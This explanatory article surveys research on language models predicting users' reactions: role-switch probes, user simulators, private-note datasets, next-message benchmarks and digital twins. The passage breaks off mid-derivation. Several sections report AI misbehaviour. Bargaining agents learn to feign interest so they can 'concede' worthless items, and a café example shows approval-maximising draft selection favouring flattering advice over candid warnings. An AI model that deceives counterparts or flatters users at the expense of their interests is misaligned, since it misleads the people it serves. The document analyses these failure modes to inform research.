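# How language models simulate their own users' reactions, and what that enables

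## What it means for a model to simulate its user

In research on language models, user simulation means predicting what a user will say, think, feel or do in response to a message. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that writes one side of a conversation. The same program can also write the user's side. Given a conversation and an unsent reply, it can guess how the user will react. Researchers use these guesses to catch misunderstandings, to fit answers to one person, to persuade, and to train new assistants without paying people to talk to them.

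### How a chat model can write both sides

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text, divided into turns that each open with a header naming the role, usually "user" or "assistant". To get an answer, the software adds an assistant header to the end and the model continues the text. If the software adds a user header instead, the same model writes what the user might type next. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) switches headers to test whether a model has learned anything about how people respond to answers. The paper presents this as a probe of the model, distinct from user simulation, which aims to imitate people well.

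Most of what a model knows about users comes from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of documents. Many people wrote those documents, and continuing a forum argument well requires some understanding of what each participant believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that a pretrained model completed. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can complete such a story sensibly only if it keeps track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

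Post-training then turns this general predictor into an assistant, mostly by training it on the assistant's turns. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example conversations and adjust it to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a common method, which sets the loss to zero on everything outside the assistant's turns. The model still reads the user's words as context, but it isn't corrected when it predicts them badly. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method for one version of the Mellum 2 model. For the version that reasons before it answers, only the final assistant turn counts toward the loss.

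Reinforcement learning often follows. It makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high score, called the reward. These outputs, too, are normally the assistant's.

The simulated user isn't cleanly separate from the assistant, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless task about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's turn, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the pretrained model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made typically gave the two results near-even odds. Post-training had apparently biased the predicted user toward what the assistant prefers. The same bias may affect the results when an assistant is asked to predict its own user.

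### The quantity to estimate

Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $a$ for a candidate reply and $u$ for the user's next message. In its simplest form, user simulation is estimating

$$P(u \mid h, a),$$

the probability of each possible next message, given the conversation and the candidate. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, use the same definition, except that they count the latest reply as part of the conversation. Generating or scoring that next message is called next-message prediction. The fuller task also covers what the user thinks, feels or does without typing it.

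The real user draws on $h$, $a$, and requirements and goals that the assistant cannot see. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) represents these hidden requirements and goals with a term $z$. The real reply comes from a distribution $U(u \mid h, a, z)$, which the assistant has to estimate without $z$. This often does little harm because the conversation reveals $z$. For example, a user who asked for a table will object to three paragraphs. When the conversation doesn't reveal $z$, a predicted reply is only a guess about missing facts. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the assistant should then ask a question, because revising based on the guess would make it overconfident.

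### Neighbouring terms

A user simulator is a separate model that plays the user in conversations, for training or testing an assistant. Developers can instruct an ordinary assistant to play the part or train a model for it. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 344,000 logged conversations between real people and ChatGPT. They reversed the usual fine-tuning, so that the model learned to produce the user's messages from a one-line summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and to produce a special signal at the point where the person stopped writing. Starting from a purely pretrained model worked better than starting from a finished assistant, and they took this as evidence that pretrained models are neutral between the two roles. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes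 the same reversal, with the training loss computed on the user's messages. However good the simulator is, an assistant that practised on it may perform worse with real people, and this drop is the gap between simulated and real users.

A user model is the information an assistant has inferred or stored about the person it is talking to, such as that she is a nurse or that she hates long answers. It doesn't predict anything by itself, but a simulation can take it as input. An assistant can also use it without a simulation, for example by looking up "hates long answers" and keeping the reply short. Personalization means adapting replies to what an assistant knows or infers about a particular user.

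A reward model predicts ratings. In the usual procedure, as Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Preference Tree Optimization*, people evaluate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns from those evaluations, and reinforcement learning steers the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model produces only a score, with no indication of what the user would say next or why. The simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on latent feedback does both jobs, first writing a private assessment of the assistant's reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and then writing the user's next message. They used the rating as a reward for training an assistant.

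Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and to use them to predict behaviour. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* lists several places where it could matter in a conversation with a model, including working out what the user is really asking for and adapting to the user as the conversation goes on. But a model can sometimes predict a user's reply without theory of mind. For example, users very often respond to faulty code by pasting the error message, and a model can learn this from frequency alone. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind unless the user's beliefs would lead to a different reply from the usual one.

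### Which user, and which reaction

A model given only $h$ and $a$ predicts an average over everyone who might have written that conversation. Suppose it predicts a 60% chance that the user will welcome a blunt answer. Every user could have about a 60% chance of welcoming it, or 60% of users could always welcome bluntness while the rest never do. Knowing who the user is would improve the prediction only a little in the first case, but would make it nearly certain in the second.

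To predict how a particular user will react, a language model estimates $P(u \mid h, a, m)$, where $m$ is a model of that user. In *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), $m is usually a profile that a language model wrote by summarizing at most 20 of the person's earliest posts or messages. *Before You Say It* (2026) instead supplies real examples of how the person communicated in similar situations in the past. The idea goes furthest in a digital twin, a model that is given one real person's record and has to answer new questions as that person would.

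Exact wording is a poor target for prediction because, as Wu and colleagues point out, even the same person may not reproduce their own reply. Someone who disagrees with a plan could write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. A model that imitates the wording may learn that this person likes emojis but still fail to predict the disagreement. Wu and colleagues therefore score predictions on six dimensions that underlie the wording: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and manner of communicating. *Before You Say It* also prompts for a short description of what the next turn will do in the conversation, rather than its exact words, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

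Users leave some of their reactions out of their messages. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to note privately, while they chatted, why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. One participant, an inexperienced traveller anxious about a trip to a conference, asked for help preparing and got a standard checklist. In a private note, the participant called the answer generic and complained that it overlooked the conference, but their next message just requested a structured breakdown. A perfect prediction of that message would have missed the dissatisfaction, which is the part of the reaction an assistant could have acted on. So far, models have had difficulty inferring such unstated reactions.

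### From prediction to choice

A prediction starts to affect what the assistant sends once there is more than one draft. The assistant writes several replies, predicts the reaction to each, scores the reactions and sends the reply with the best average score. With $A$ for the set of drafts and $S$ for the scoring rule,

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P(\cdot \mid h, a)} \big[\, S(h, a, u) \,\big].$$

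In practice a program estimates the average by sampling a few simulated reactions per draft.

The method predates today's chatbots. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that bargained in English over books, hats and balls. Neither side could see what the items were worth to the other. Before each turn, the program wrote 10 candidate messages and simulated 5 continuations of the bargaining for each, using one network to generate both speakers' lines. It then sent the message that led to the most points on average. Against human opponents, this raised the program's mean score from 4.7 to 5.2 out of 10, while the opponents' mean fell from 5.8 to 5.4.

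Because $S$ counted only the program's own points in this project, the agents sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later, though nobody had designed them to deceive. The people in the training data were generally honest, so a program that only imitates them will seldom produce a deceptive message, but a program that maximizes points will choose one whenever that earns more points.

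Baruch and colleagues apply the same loop to counselling, with a different $S$. A simulated patient who smokes or is obese continues the conversation from each candidate reply for up to five steps, and an evaluator model fills in questionnaires on satisfaction with the session and on the working relationship. The best and worst candidates become a training pair. The simulation runs only during training, and the finished assistant answers directly.

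An invented example shows how much depends on $S$. A user plans to put her savings into a café and asks an assistant what it thinks. The candid draft warns that the rent is too high for the expected sales and that the budget has no reserve for a slow winter. The flattering draft praises the concept and encourages her to sign the lease. Of 20 simulated reactions to each draft, 12 approve of the candid one and 17 approve of the flattering one, which gives the approval figures below. Benefit is how well the advice would serve her over the following year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

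| Draft | Predicted approval | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Flattering | 0.85 | 0.3 |

The flattering draft scores higher if $S$ is approval (0.85 to 0.60), and the candid draft scores higher if $S$ is benefit (0.8 to 0.3), even though the predictions about the user are identical in both cases. Mixing the two still requires choosing a weight. With weight $w$ on approval and $1-w$ on benefit, the candid draft scores $0.8 - 0.2w$ and the flattering draft scores $0.3 + 0.55w$, so the flattering draft scores higher when $w$ exceeds two thirds.

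Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It works here because approval is gameable feedback, meaning that an assistant can win it in ways that don't serve the person giving it. If the assistant leaves out the rent problem to keep the user happy, that is manipulation, which means influencing someone by exploiting weaknesses or hiding relevant facts instead of giving good reasons. Training that rewards approval can turn such a choice into a habit.

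The assistant could instead use the same 20 reactions to improve the candid draft. Suppose most of the 8 unhappy ones complain that the reply condemns the plan without offering a way to fix it. The assistant keeps the warning and adds the highest rent the café could afford and the size of the reserve it would need. Approval might rise to 0.70 and benefit to 0.85, since she now has something to act on. The assistant would still choose the flattering draft if it went by approval alone.

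Repair can also go wrong. Zeng and colleagues' assistant revises a draft until the predicted reply suggests a satisfied user or it runs out of allowed revisions, and in the café case the quickest way to get such a reply is to delete the warning. Their training, however, rewards success at the task, minus a small penalty for the user's effort, rather than predicted satisfaction. That works for mathematics and code, where a reference answer or a set of tests can determine whether the task succeeded.

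There is no answer key for the café, and the benefit column is much harder to fill in than the approval column. A simulated reaction covers only what the user can notice at the time. Naous and colleagues build this limit into their simulator. The private thoughts it generates for the user may cover whether the assistant followed instructions or got the format right, but not matters that a user couldn't realistically judge. This makes the simulated user more lifelike, but it also means that the predicted rating can stay high when the reply contains a mistake the user can't spot. One way to get closer to benefit is hindsight feedback, a rating the user gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences of following the advice.

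## Predicting a user's next message and unspoken reaction

An assistant that chooses replies by predicting how users will react depends on the quality of those predictions. Two experiments from spring 2026 tested how good such predictions are. Shekkizhar and colleagues used the header switch, without telling the model to imitate a person, and Jin and colleagues compared models' guesses with people's private notes.

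### Continuing in the user's role

In the first experiment, a model answers a question as the assistant and then writes the next message under a user header. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, judges whether that message is a genuine follow-up, one that reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation. The message fails if it repeats the question, continues as the assistant, or sets an unrelated task.

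Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 11 models: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two of gpt-oss, and GLM-4.7. They used questions from five datasets with checkable answers so that they could compare accuracy with the rate of follow-ups. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The other two are the main version of GPQA, which consists of expert science questions, and a smaller selection from it called Diamond.

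In one successful case, Qwen3.5-9B answered a question about a journey from the Large Magellanic Cloud to Earth, then wrote a reply as the user, pointing out that the question never gave the distance and asking where the assistant had got it. In a typical failure, Qwen3.5-27B correctly worked out how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost, then, as the user, repeated the original question word for word. It repeated the question on every GSM8K problem when set to always write the most likely text.

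That condition matters because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software has to pick one. With $z_x$ for the model's raw score for token $x$, the probability of picking $x$ is

$$p_T(x) = \frac{\exp(z_x/T)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(z_{x'}/T)},$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. As $T$ approaches 0, the software always picks the top token. At $T = 1$, it samples from the model's own probabilities. The results for the Qwen3.5 family on GSM8K differ greatly between the two settings:

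| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy (%) | Follow-ups at $T=0$ (%) | Follow-ups at $T=1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| 2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| 9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 35B-A3B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| 122B-A10B | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 397B-A17B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 |

The number before the first B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Accuracy more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the follow-up rate at $T=0$ never exceeds 1%. At $T=1$ every model produces some follow-ups, but size is a poor guide to how many, since the smallest model, at 0.8B, has the third-highest rate of the eight. The last three models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (3, 10 and 17 billion). The two highest rates belong to the two models that use the most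 parameters per token, but this is at best a weak trend because the 0.8B model comes next.

The 22% for Qwen3.5-27B roughly estimates the probability that the model gave to genuine follow-ups all along. Picking the top token can hide a probability that large because the repeated question is one fixed string, while a follow-up could take thousands of forms. Each form can be unlikely even if together they make up a fifth of the total.

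Shekkizhar and colleagues also changed the assistant's answer to test whether the generated user turn would change. First they cut off at least the last quarter of each answer. On GSM8K at $T=0$, this raised the follow-up rate from 1.0% to 55.0% for GLM-4.7 and from 0.0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b. Many of these follow-ups asked the assistant to finish the answer. Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at zero. Then they added a general question such as "What do you think?" to the end of complete answers. On IFBench, this raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7 changed the wording of 99% of its user turns, but its rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.0%. Qwen3.5-27B changed only 6.3% of its turns and produced no genuine follow-ups.

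The measure therefore picks up sensitivity to the answer, at least in some models, but its exact values are less reliable. People who labelled samples without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, 90.5% of the time, but an earlier, smaller judge model had been much more lenient. On one set of conversations, replacing it cut the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 43.0% to 16.1%. The paper also gives two baselines for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, 20.7% in the main results and 1.0% in the truncation test.

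The judge can label a turn "genuine" even when hardly any user would send it. One such turn from gpt-oss-120b consisted of private reasoning about whether a certain molecule is chiral, which the assistant had left unresolved. The judge accepted it because it built on the assistant's answer. The gpt-oss models had the highest rates of genuine turns on GPQA Diamond at $T=0$, about 17% to 21%, but some of those turns may just be the assistant continuing to solve the problem.

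### What a failed user turn proves

A model that fails to write a plausible follow-up may be unable to anticipate a user's reaction, or it may have the ability but give a higher probability to something else in the user's role. The second explanation fits most Qwen models better, since sampling brings follow-ups out. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss never learned such continuations for GSM8K and IFBench questions, because sampling barely helps there. At $T=1$, gpt-oss-120b still had a follow-up rate of only 0.1% on GSM8K. But when an answer was truncated, the same model asked for the rest in many cases. It can therefore react to an answer when there is an obvious reason to, and a user has little reason to reply to a complete, correct solution to a school problem.

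Real users often stop at that point. The test counts an empty turn as a failure, so a model gets no credit for predicting this, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B often wrote an empty turn or a single token. Moving on to another problem would also be realistic, but it affects the results less because new tasks made up under 2% of turns in each model family. The common failures weren't plausible user behaviour. Qwen models repeated the prompt in 78.5% of cases, gpt-oss models repeated or continued the assistant's text in 70.2%, and GLM-4.7 wrote plans for an answer in 43.0%.

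Training may explain why models rarely write genuine follow-ups. If developers fine-tune a model mostly on single questions and answers, the text after a user header is nearly always a new question. Setting the loss to zero on users' turns also means that training doesn't correct the model's poor predictions of them. Shekkizhar and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, but two of their results support this explanation. Qwen3.5-2B produced genuine follow-ups to at most 2% of the benchmark answers at $T=0$, but to 36.7% when it continued multi-turn health conversations from the HealthBench dataset. Its rates also rose after training with CollabLLM, a method that rewards replies for how well the rest of the conversation goes.

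A failure is therefore evidence about what a model writes by default under a user header, but only weak evidence about what it knows about users. All 11 models have open weights, which let the researchers edit the chat template. The rates may not carry over to closed models such as Claude, because training recipes differ so much between model families. The coin-flip test showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can finish a half-written user message, which is easier than reacting to an answer.

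### What people think but don't type

Jin and colleagues explicitly instructed models to predict the user, and could check the predictions against users' real thoughts. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant chose two everyday tasks and spent up to 10 minutes on each, chatting with one of 20 models without knowing which. Participants typed their reasons and reactions into boxes that the model couldn't see. The dataset, ThoughtTrace, contains 10,174 of these notes from 2,155 conversations.

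Asking participants for notes may have changed what they thought. The tutorial told them that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes, and the reaction box asked where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, someone who expects to write down a reaction may form a clearer or more extreme one, because such a reaction is easier to put into words. The notes also leave out whatever participants couldn't notice or express about their reactions. They are the best available record of what users think during a chat, but someone who wasn't taking notes might have had no definite opinion of many of the answers.

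GPT-5.4 scored how much of each note the user's messages conveyed, from 1 (none of it) to 5 (all of it). Reasons averaged 3.22 when compared with the message they explained. Reactions averaged 2.00 when compared with the user's next message, and the scoring guide defines a 2 as a vague or incidental connection.

The reactions that users leave out of their messages are mostly approval, so this low score is not a sign that they mainly hide complaints. GPT-5.4 classified 72.2% of the reactions as clearly positive and another 3.4% as positive with a small request. The remaining 24.4% criticized the content, the presentation or the amount of material. A rough comparison with what users type comes from Naous and colleagues, who had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 user turns from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 14% of the turns criticized the assistant, 1% praised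 it and 85% did neither. The two projects studied different people and used different categories, but satisfied users usually seem to just type their next request.

Users also leave many complaints unsaid. In the same set of ThoughtTrace conversations, Jin and colleagues found 1,000 usable cases of dissatisfaction in the notes and only 450 in the messages. Whatever they had written in their notes, most unhappy users continued with the task and rarely left or started over, so an assistant can't conclude from a follow-up question that its last answer satisfied the user.

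### Guessing reasons and reactions

Jin and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to guess each note in one sentence. A model from a different company scored how closely each guess matched the real note, again from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the guess captures part of the note but misses its core. The three models averaged 2.93 for reasons, where all scored similarly, and 2.54 for reactions. Gemini scored 2.87 for reactions, well ahead of the other two (2.36 and 2.40).

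The models had an easier task in one way than an assistant comparing drafts, because they could read the user's next message, if there was one, whereas an assistant has to guess the reaction before it sends anything. The extra information didn't always help. One user gave their height and weight and asked for a three-day workout split. The assistant sent about 1,200 words, including unrequested nutrition advice, and the user next asked for a five-day diet. Gemini inferred that the user was satisfied with the workout plan, but in their note, the user complained about the nutrition advice and the tips, since they had asked only for the split. Most people would probably have made the same mistake, because asking for a diet after receiving nutrition advice suggests that the user liked the advice.

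That example shows a limit that a better model may not overcome. Several reactions can fit the same conversation, and the user's actual reaction may depend on something they never mention, such as impatience with long answers. A model could correctly spread its probability over those reactions and still score badly, because the test accepts only one sentence and compares it with one note.

The judges also make errors. Another user, on the way to the gym, asked for a quick meal and got a recipe with nutritional values. The user's note called it a really good answer, but their next message said they had no microwave and asked for other ideas. GPT-5.4 guessed that the user liked the quick, practical suggestion but couldn't use part of it. The judge scored this guess 1 out of 5, meaning no meaningful overlap with the note, although both praise the answer. The guess arguably also described the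 user's situation fairly, including the problem that the note left out.

In a later retest, *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to guess the reasons behind 1,000 ThoughtTrace messages. The guesses averaged 3.65, with 60.9% scoring 4 or 5. The three frontier models averaged 2.93, but the difference doesn't show that Qwen understands users better, because the set-up also changed. The retest prompt allowed several reasons per message, each with an explanation, which gives a guess more chances to overlap with the note, and a different judge scored the guesses. The retest didn't cover reactions.

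Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was one of the models that produced no genuine follow-ups in the role-switch test on GSM8K at $T=0$, yet when prompted, it could often explain why a person had sent a message. Explaining an existing message is easier than predicting one, so this doesn't prove that the model could have written good follow-ups. But it does make it less likely that the model failed because it has no knowledge of users.

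### Predicting the next message

Jin and colleagues also measured how much the notes help models predict the user's next message. The same three models predicted each message twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the user's earlier reasons and reactions added. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 on how close it was in meaning to the actual message.

| Model | Conversation only | With notes |
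|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Average | 21.6 | 30.6 |

The notes raised the average by 9 points, or about 42%. Typical notes would probably help less, because Jin and colleagues kept only cases whose notes a model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for informativeness. Even with these notes, the average prediction was only slightly better than minimal overlap, which is 25 on the guide's scale, where 50 is a partial match that misses the core.

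In one conversation, a user asked what to do in Paris and received a five-day itinerary of roughly 1,500 words. From the conversation alone, two of the three models predicted that the user would accept the itinerary and supply details such as travel dates or interests. When the models also saw the user's private note, which complained of too much data, all three predicted a request for a short list, and the user did ask for the top three things to do. Notes could also mislead, because a model still has to predict which of the user's thoughts will appear in the message. A beginner at the piano wrote privately that the answers had too many bullet points. Given that note, Gemini predicted that the user would ask for paragraphs, but the real message didn't mention formatting and asked for advice on classical music and jazz.

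Much of the difficulty of predicting a user's next message comes from conversations that give too little information to infer it. In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of next-message prediction from logged chats. They had a model remove chats whose last user message couldn't be inferred from what came before, for instance because the user changed the subject or brought in private facts. This removed about 80% of the public-log conversations that had already passed basic cleaning. Human reviewers checked 400 of the final decisions to keep or drop a conversation and agreed with 92% of them.

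Even on the conversations that remained, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 41 and 51 out of 100, depending on the source of the chats and how much history it received. A score of 50 means a prediction has the right topic but the wrong question. These scores are higher than Jin and colleagues' 21.6 partly because Chen and colleagues had removed the unpredictable cases and counted the best of three guesses. The two studies also used different scales. The scores are unlikely to result from idiosyncratic judging, since the judges' ratings correlated with human experts' ratings at 0.76 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

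Extra guesses helped surprisingly little. On the WildChat part of the test, going from one guess to three raised Gemini's score only from 49.2 to 50.7. By comparison, if a conversation could continue in five equally likely directions, one guess would be right 20% of the time and three different guesses 60% of the time. Either Gemini's three guesses were much alike, or the real message was usually unlike any of them. Both would be a problem for an assistant that samples simulated reactions to compare drafts, because 20 samples that all make the same mistake are little more useful than one.

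An assistant may not need to predict the exact message if the main aim is to anticipate objections. Naous and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a summary of what the user wanted and had it write the user's next turn at 9,484 points in WildChat conversations. They then checked whether the simulated user complained where the real one had. Gemini scored 0.79 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a simulation misses real complaints or invents new ones. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations with complaints, so real users complained at 37% of these points, and a simulated user that always complained would score about 0.53. Gemini's ratings of the user's satisfaction were less reliable, correlating at only 0.49 with reference ratings that Gemini had also produced, from the logs, rather than ratings from the users.

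### Training on the notes

Private notes can also improve an assistant directly. Jin and colleagues took answers that had drawn a dissatisfied note and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one to address the complaint. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 pairs of original and rewritten answers using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the better answer in each pair. For comparison, they made other pairs in which GPT-5.4 worked from the user's next message instead of the note. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The win rates below are corrected for style.

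| Training data | Pairs | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3.5-4B) | – | 22.5 |
| WildChat, rewritten from messages | 1,000 | 41.5 |
| ThoughtTrace, rewritten from messages | 450 | 43.6 |
| ThoughtTrace, rewritten from notes | 1,000 | 48.1 |

Rewriting answers in light of what users typed next, without any private notes, produced 21.1 of the 25.6 points gained. Much of that probably comes from learning to imitate GPT-5.4, a far stronger model. The notes account for the other 4.5 points, but they provided both better descriptions of what was wrong and more than twice as many pairs, so the comparison mixes two causes. The number of pairs can't be all that matters, because 1,000 pairs from WildChat did worse than 450 from ThoughtTrace. A run with 450 pairs rewritten from notes would separate the two causes.

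Arena-Hard also tests answers to strangers' requests, so the improvement doesn't show that the trained model predicts users any better. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used the notes to predict users, by training a user simulator to write a private thought before each message.

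## Predicting one person's answers from that person's record

The models that predicted ThoughtTrace users' reactions used only one short conversation. A digital twin uses much more information about a person, such as a two-hour interview or hundreds of survey answers. Researchers have mostly tested twins on survey questions, where they can compare each predicted answer with the person's real one.

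### Building and scoring a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 adults in the United States for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked fixed questions about their life, work and politics and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. Participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money.

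Building a twin this way takes no training. The researchers put the transcript into a model's prompt, told the model to imitate the participant, and added a few survey questions. They dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, which left 150. The transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of these, and enough information to infer the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work.

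Two weeks later, the participants answered everything except the interview again. They repeated their earlier GSS answer only 79.5% of the time, since people misread questions, change their minds or never had a firm opinion. A twin that misses an answer the person wouldn't repeat hasn't necessarily misjudged the person, so the researchers compare the two rates:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the twin matches the person's first answer}}{\text{how often the person's second answer matches it}}$$

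A score of 1 means that the twin predicts people's answers as well as their own earlier or later answers do. A twin can score higher. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question with 80% probability each time, independently. Two of their answers agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, but a twin that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time.

In the original analysis, which used GPT-4o, twins built from interviews had a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the GSS. For twins that knew only demographic facts, such as age, race and party, the figure was 0.74, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, quote it. A 2026 revision of the paper puts it at 0.71 and adds twins built with Claude Opus 5.5:

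| Record given to the model | GPT-4o, raw (%) | GPT-4o, normalized | Opus 5.5, raw (%) | Opus 5.5, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2 | 0.71 | 60.4 | 0.77 |
| Survey answers | 64.9 | 0.82 | 69.3 | 0.88 |
| Interview | 65.6 | 0.83 | 69.4 | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3 | 0.86 | 72.8 | 0.92 |

These normalized scores are less impressive than they look, because a guesser who knows nothing about the individual also does well. Always choosing the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, a normalized accuracy of about 0.75. Twins given only demographics were only slightly more accurate than that with Opus 5.5, and less accurate with GPT-4o. The Opus 5.5 interview twins closed half of the gap between 59.3% and the participants' own 79.5%, and adding survey answers raised that to two thirds.

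A conventional statistical classifier that used survey answers and demographics reached 72.6%, about the same as the best twins in the table. But it had to learn from about 840 other participants' answers to each question. A twin doesn't need those answers, which matters for an assistant because it has no reactions to a new reply before sending it.

Predictions were less accurate for the economic games, in which participants decided, for instance, how much money to give to a stranger or put into a shared pot. Interview twins had normalized scores of 0.66 with GPT-4o and 0.48 with Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 twins given only demographics scored 0.61. No version came noticeably closer to people's choices than guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money is at stake. Three of the researchers co-founded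 Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after designing the study and collecting the data.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from surveys instead. Over three waves, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, knowledge, finances and choices, and in a fourth wave they answered 88 of them again. GPT-4.1 mini received each person's other answers and predicted those 88. The scoring gives partial credit. Each score is one minus the prediction's error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a prediction of 6 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83 if the person chose 5.

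The twins' raw accuracy was 0.72, against 0.82 for people's own second answers, and the ratio of the two gives a normalized accuracy of 0.88. Random answers scored 0.59 under this lenient rule, or about 0.72 after normalizing. The twins' accuracy was therefore only a little more than halfway between that of random guessing and that of people's own second answers.

Some of the twins' errors came from knowing more than the people they simulated. When the researchers asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, so a misleading number in the question didn't sway them as it did people. Only 4% of twins refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death but prevented a deadlier flu, compared with about 45% of people.

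### The funhouse-mirrors study

Both projects relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which the models may have seen in training. For a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Acting as each person's twin, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions using that person's full record of more than 500 answers. To find out what the record contributed, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts, and separately with no personal information (an "empty persona").

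| Record given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy again gives partial credit. The full record raised it by only 0.014 over giving the model no information about the person (the empty persona), and its lead over demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation column measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. The full record helped more here, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The empty persona's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. Changing the model or its settings raised the correlation to at most 0.232.

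Peng and colleagues trace the weak results to five distortions. Park and colleagues later checked for the same five in their Opus 5.5 twins, on their own questions:

| Distortion | Survey twins, GPT-4.1 | Interview-and-survey twins, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Answers closer to the empty persona's than to the person's | Match the person 73% of the time, the empty persona 64% |
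| Stereotyping | Answers closer to a demographic twin's than to the person's | Match the person 73% of the time, a demographic twin 69% |
| Representation bias | More accurate for people with higher education and income, and for political moderates | Gaps by education and income no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological biases | Too favourable to people and to technology | Slightly too trusting of people, no partisan lean |
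| Hyper-rationality | Near-perfect factual knowledge, few human errors of judgment | No improvement over demographic twins in the economic games |

Newer models and richer records seem to have reduced most of these problems, although the two projects used different questions, which makes it hard to say by how much. Another large distortion remains, which is that twins overreact to changes in a scenario. In five published experiments, the median effect for the twins in the right-hand column was 4.9 times the real one. An assistant that tries two drafts on a simulated user is making the same kind of comparison, so it may predict a strong preference for one when the real user would hardly notice the difference.

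### Why both findings can hold

The encouraging and discouraging results partly measure different things. Write $y_{ij}$ for person $i$'s answer to question $j$, and split it into two parts,

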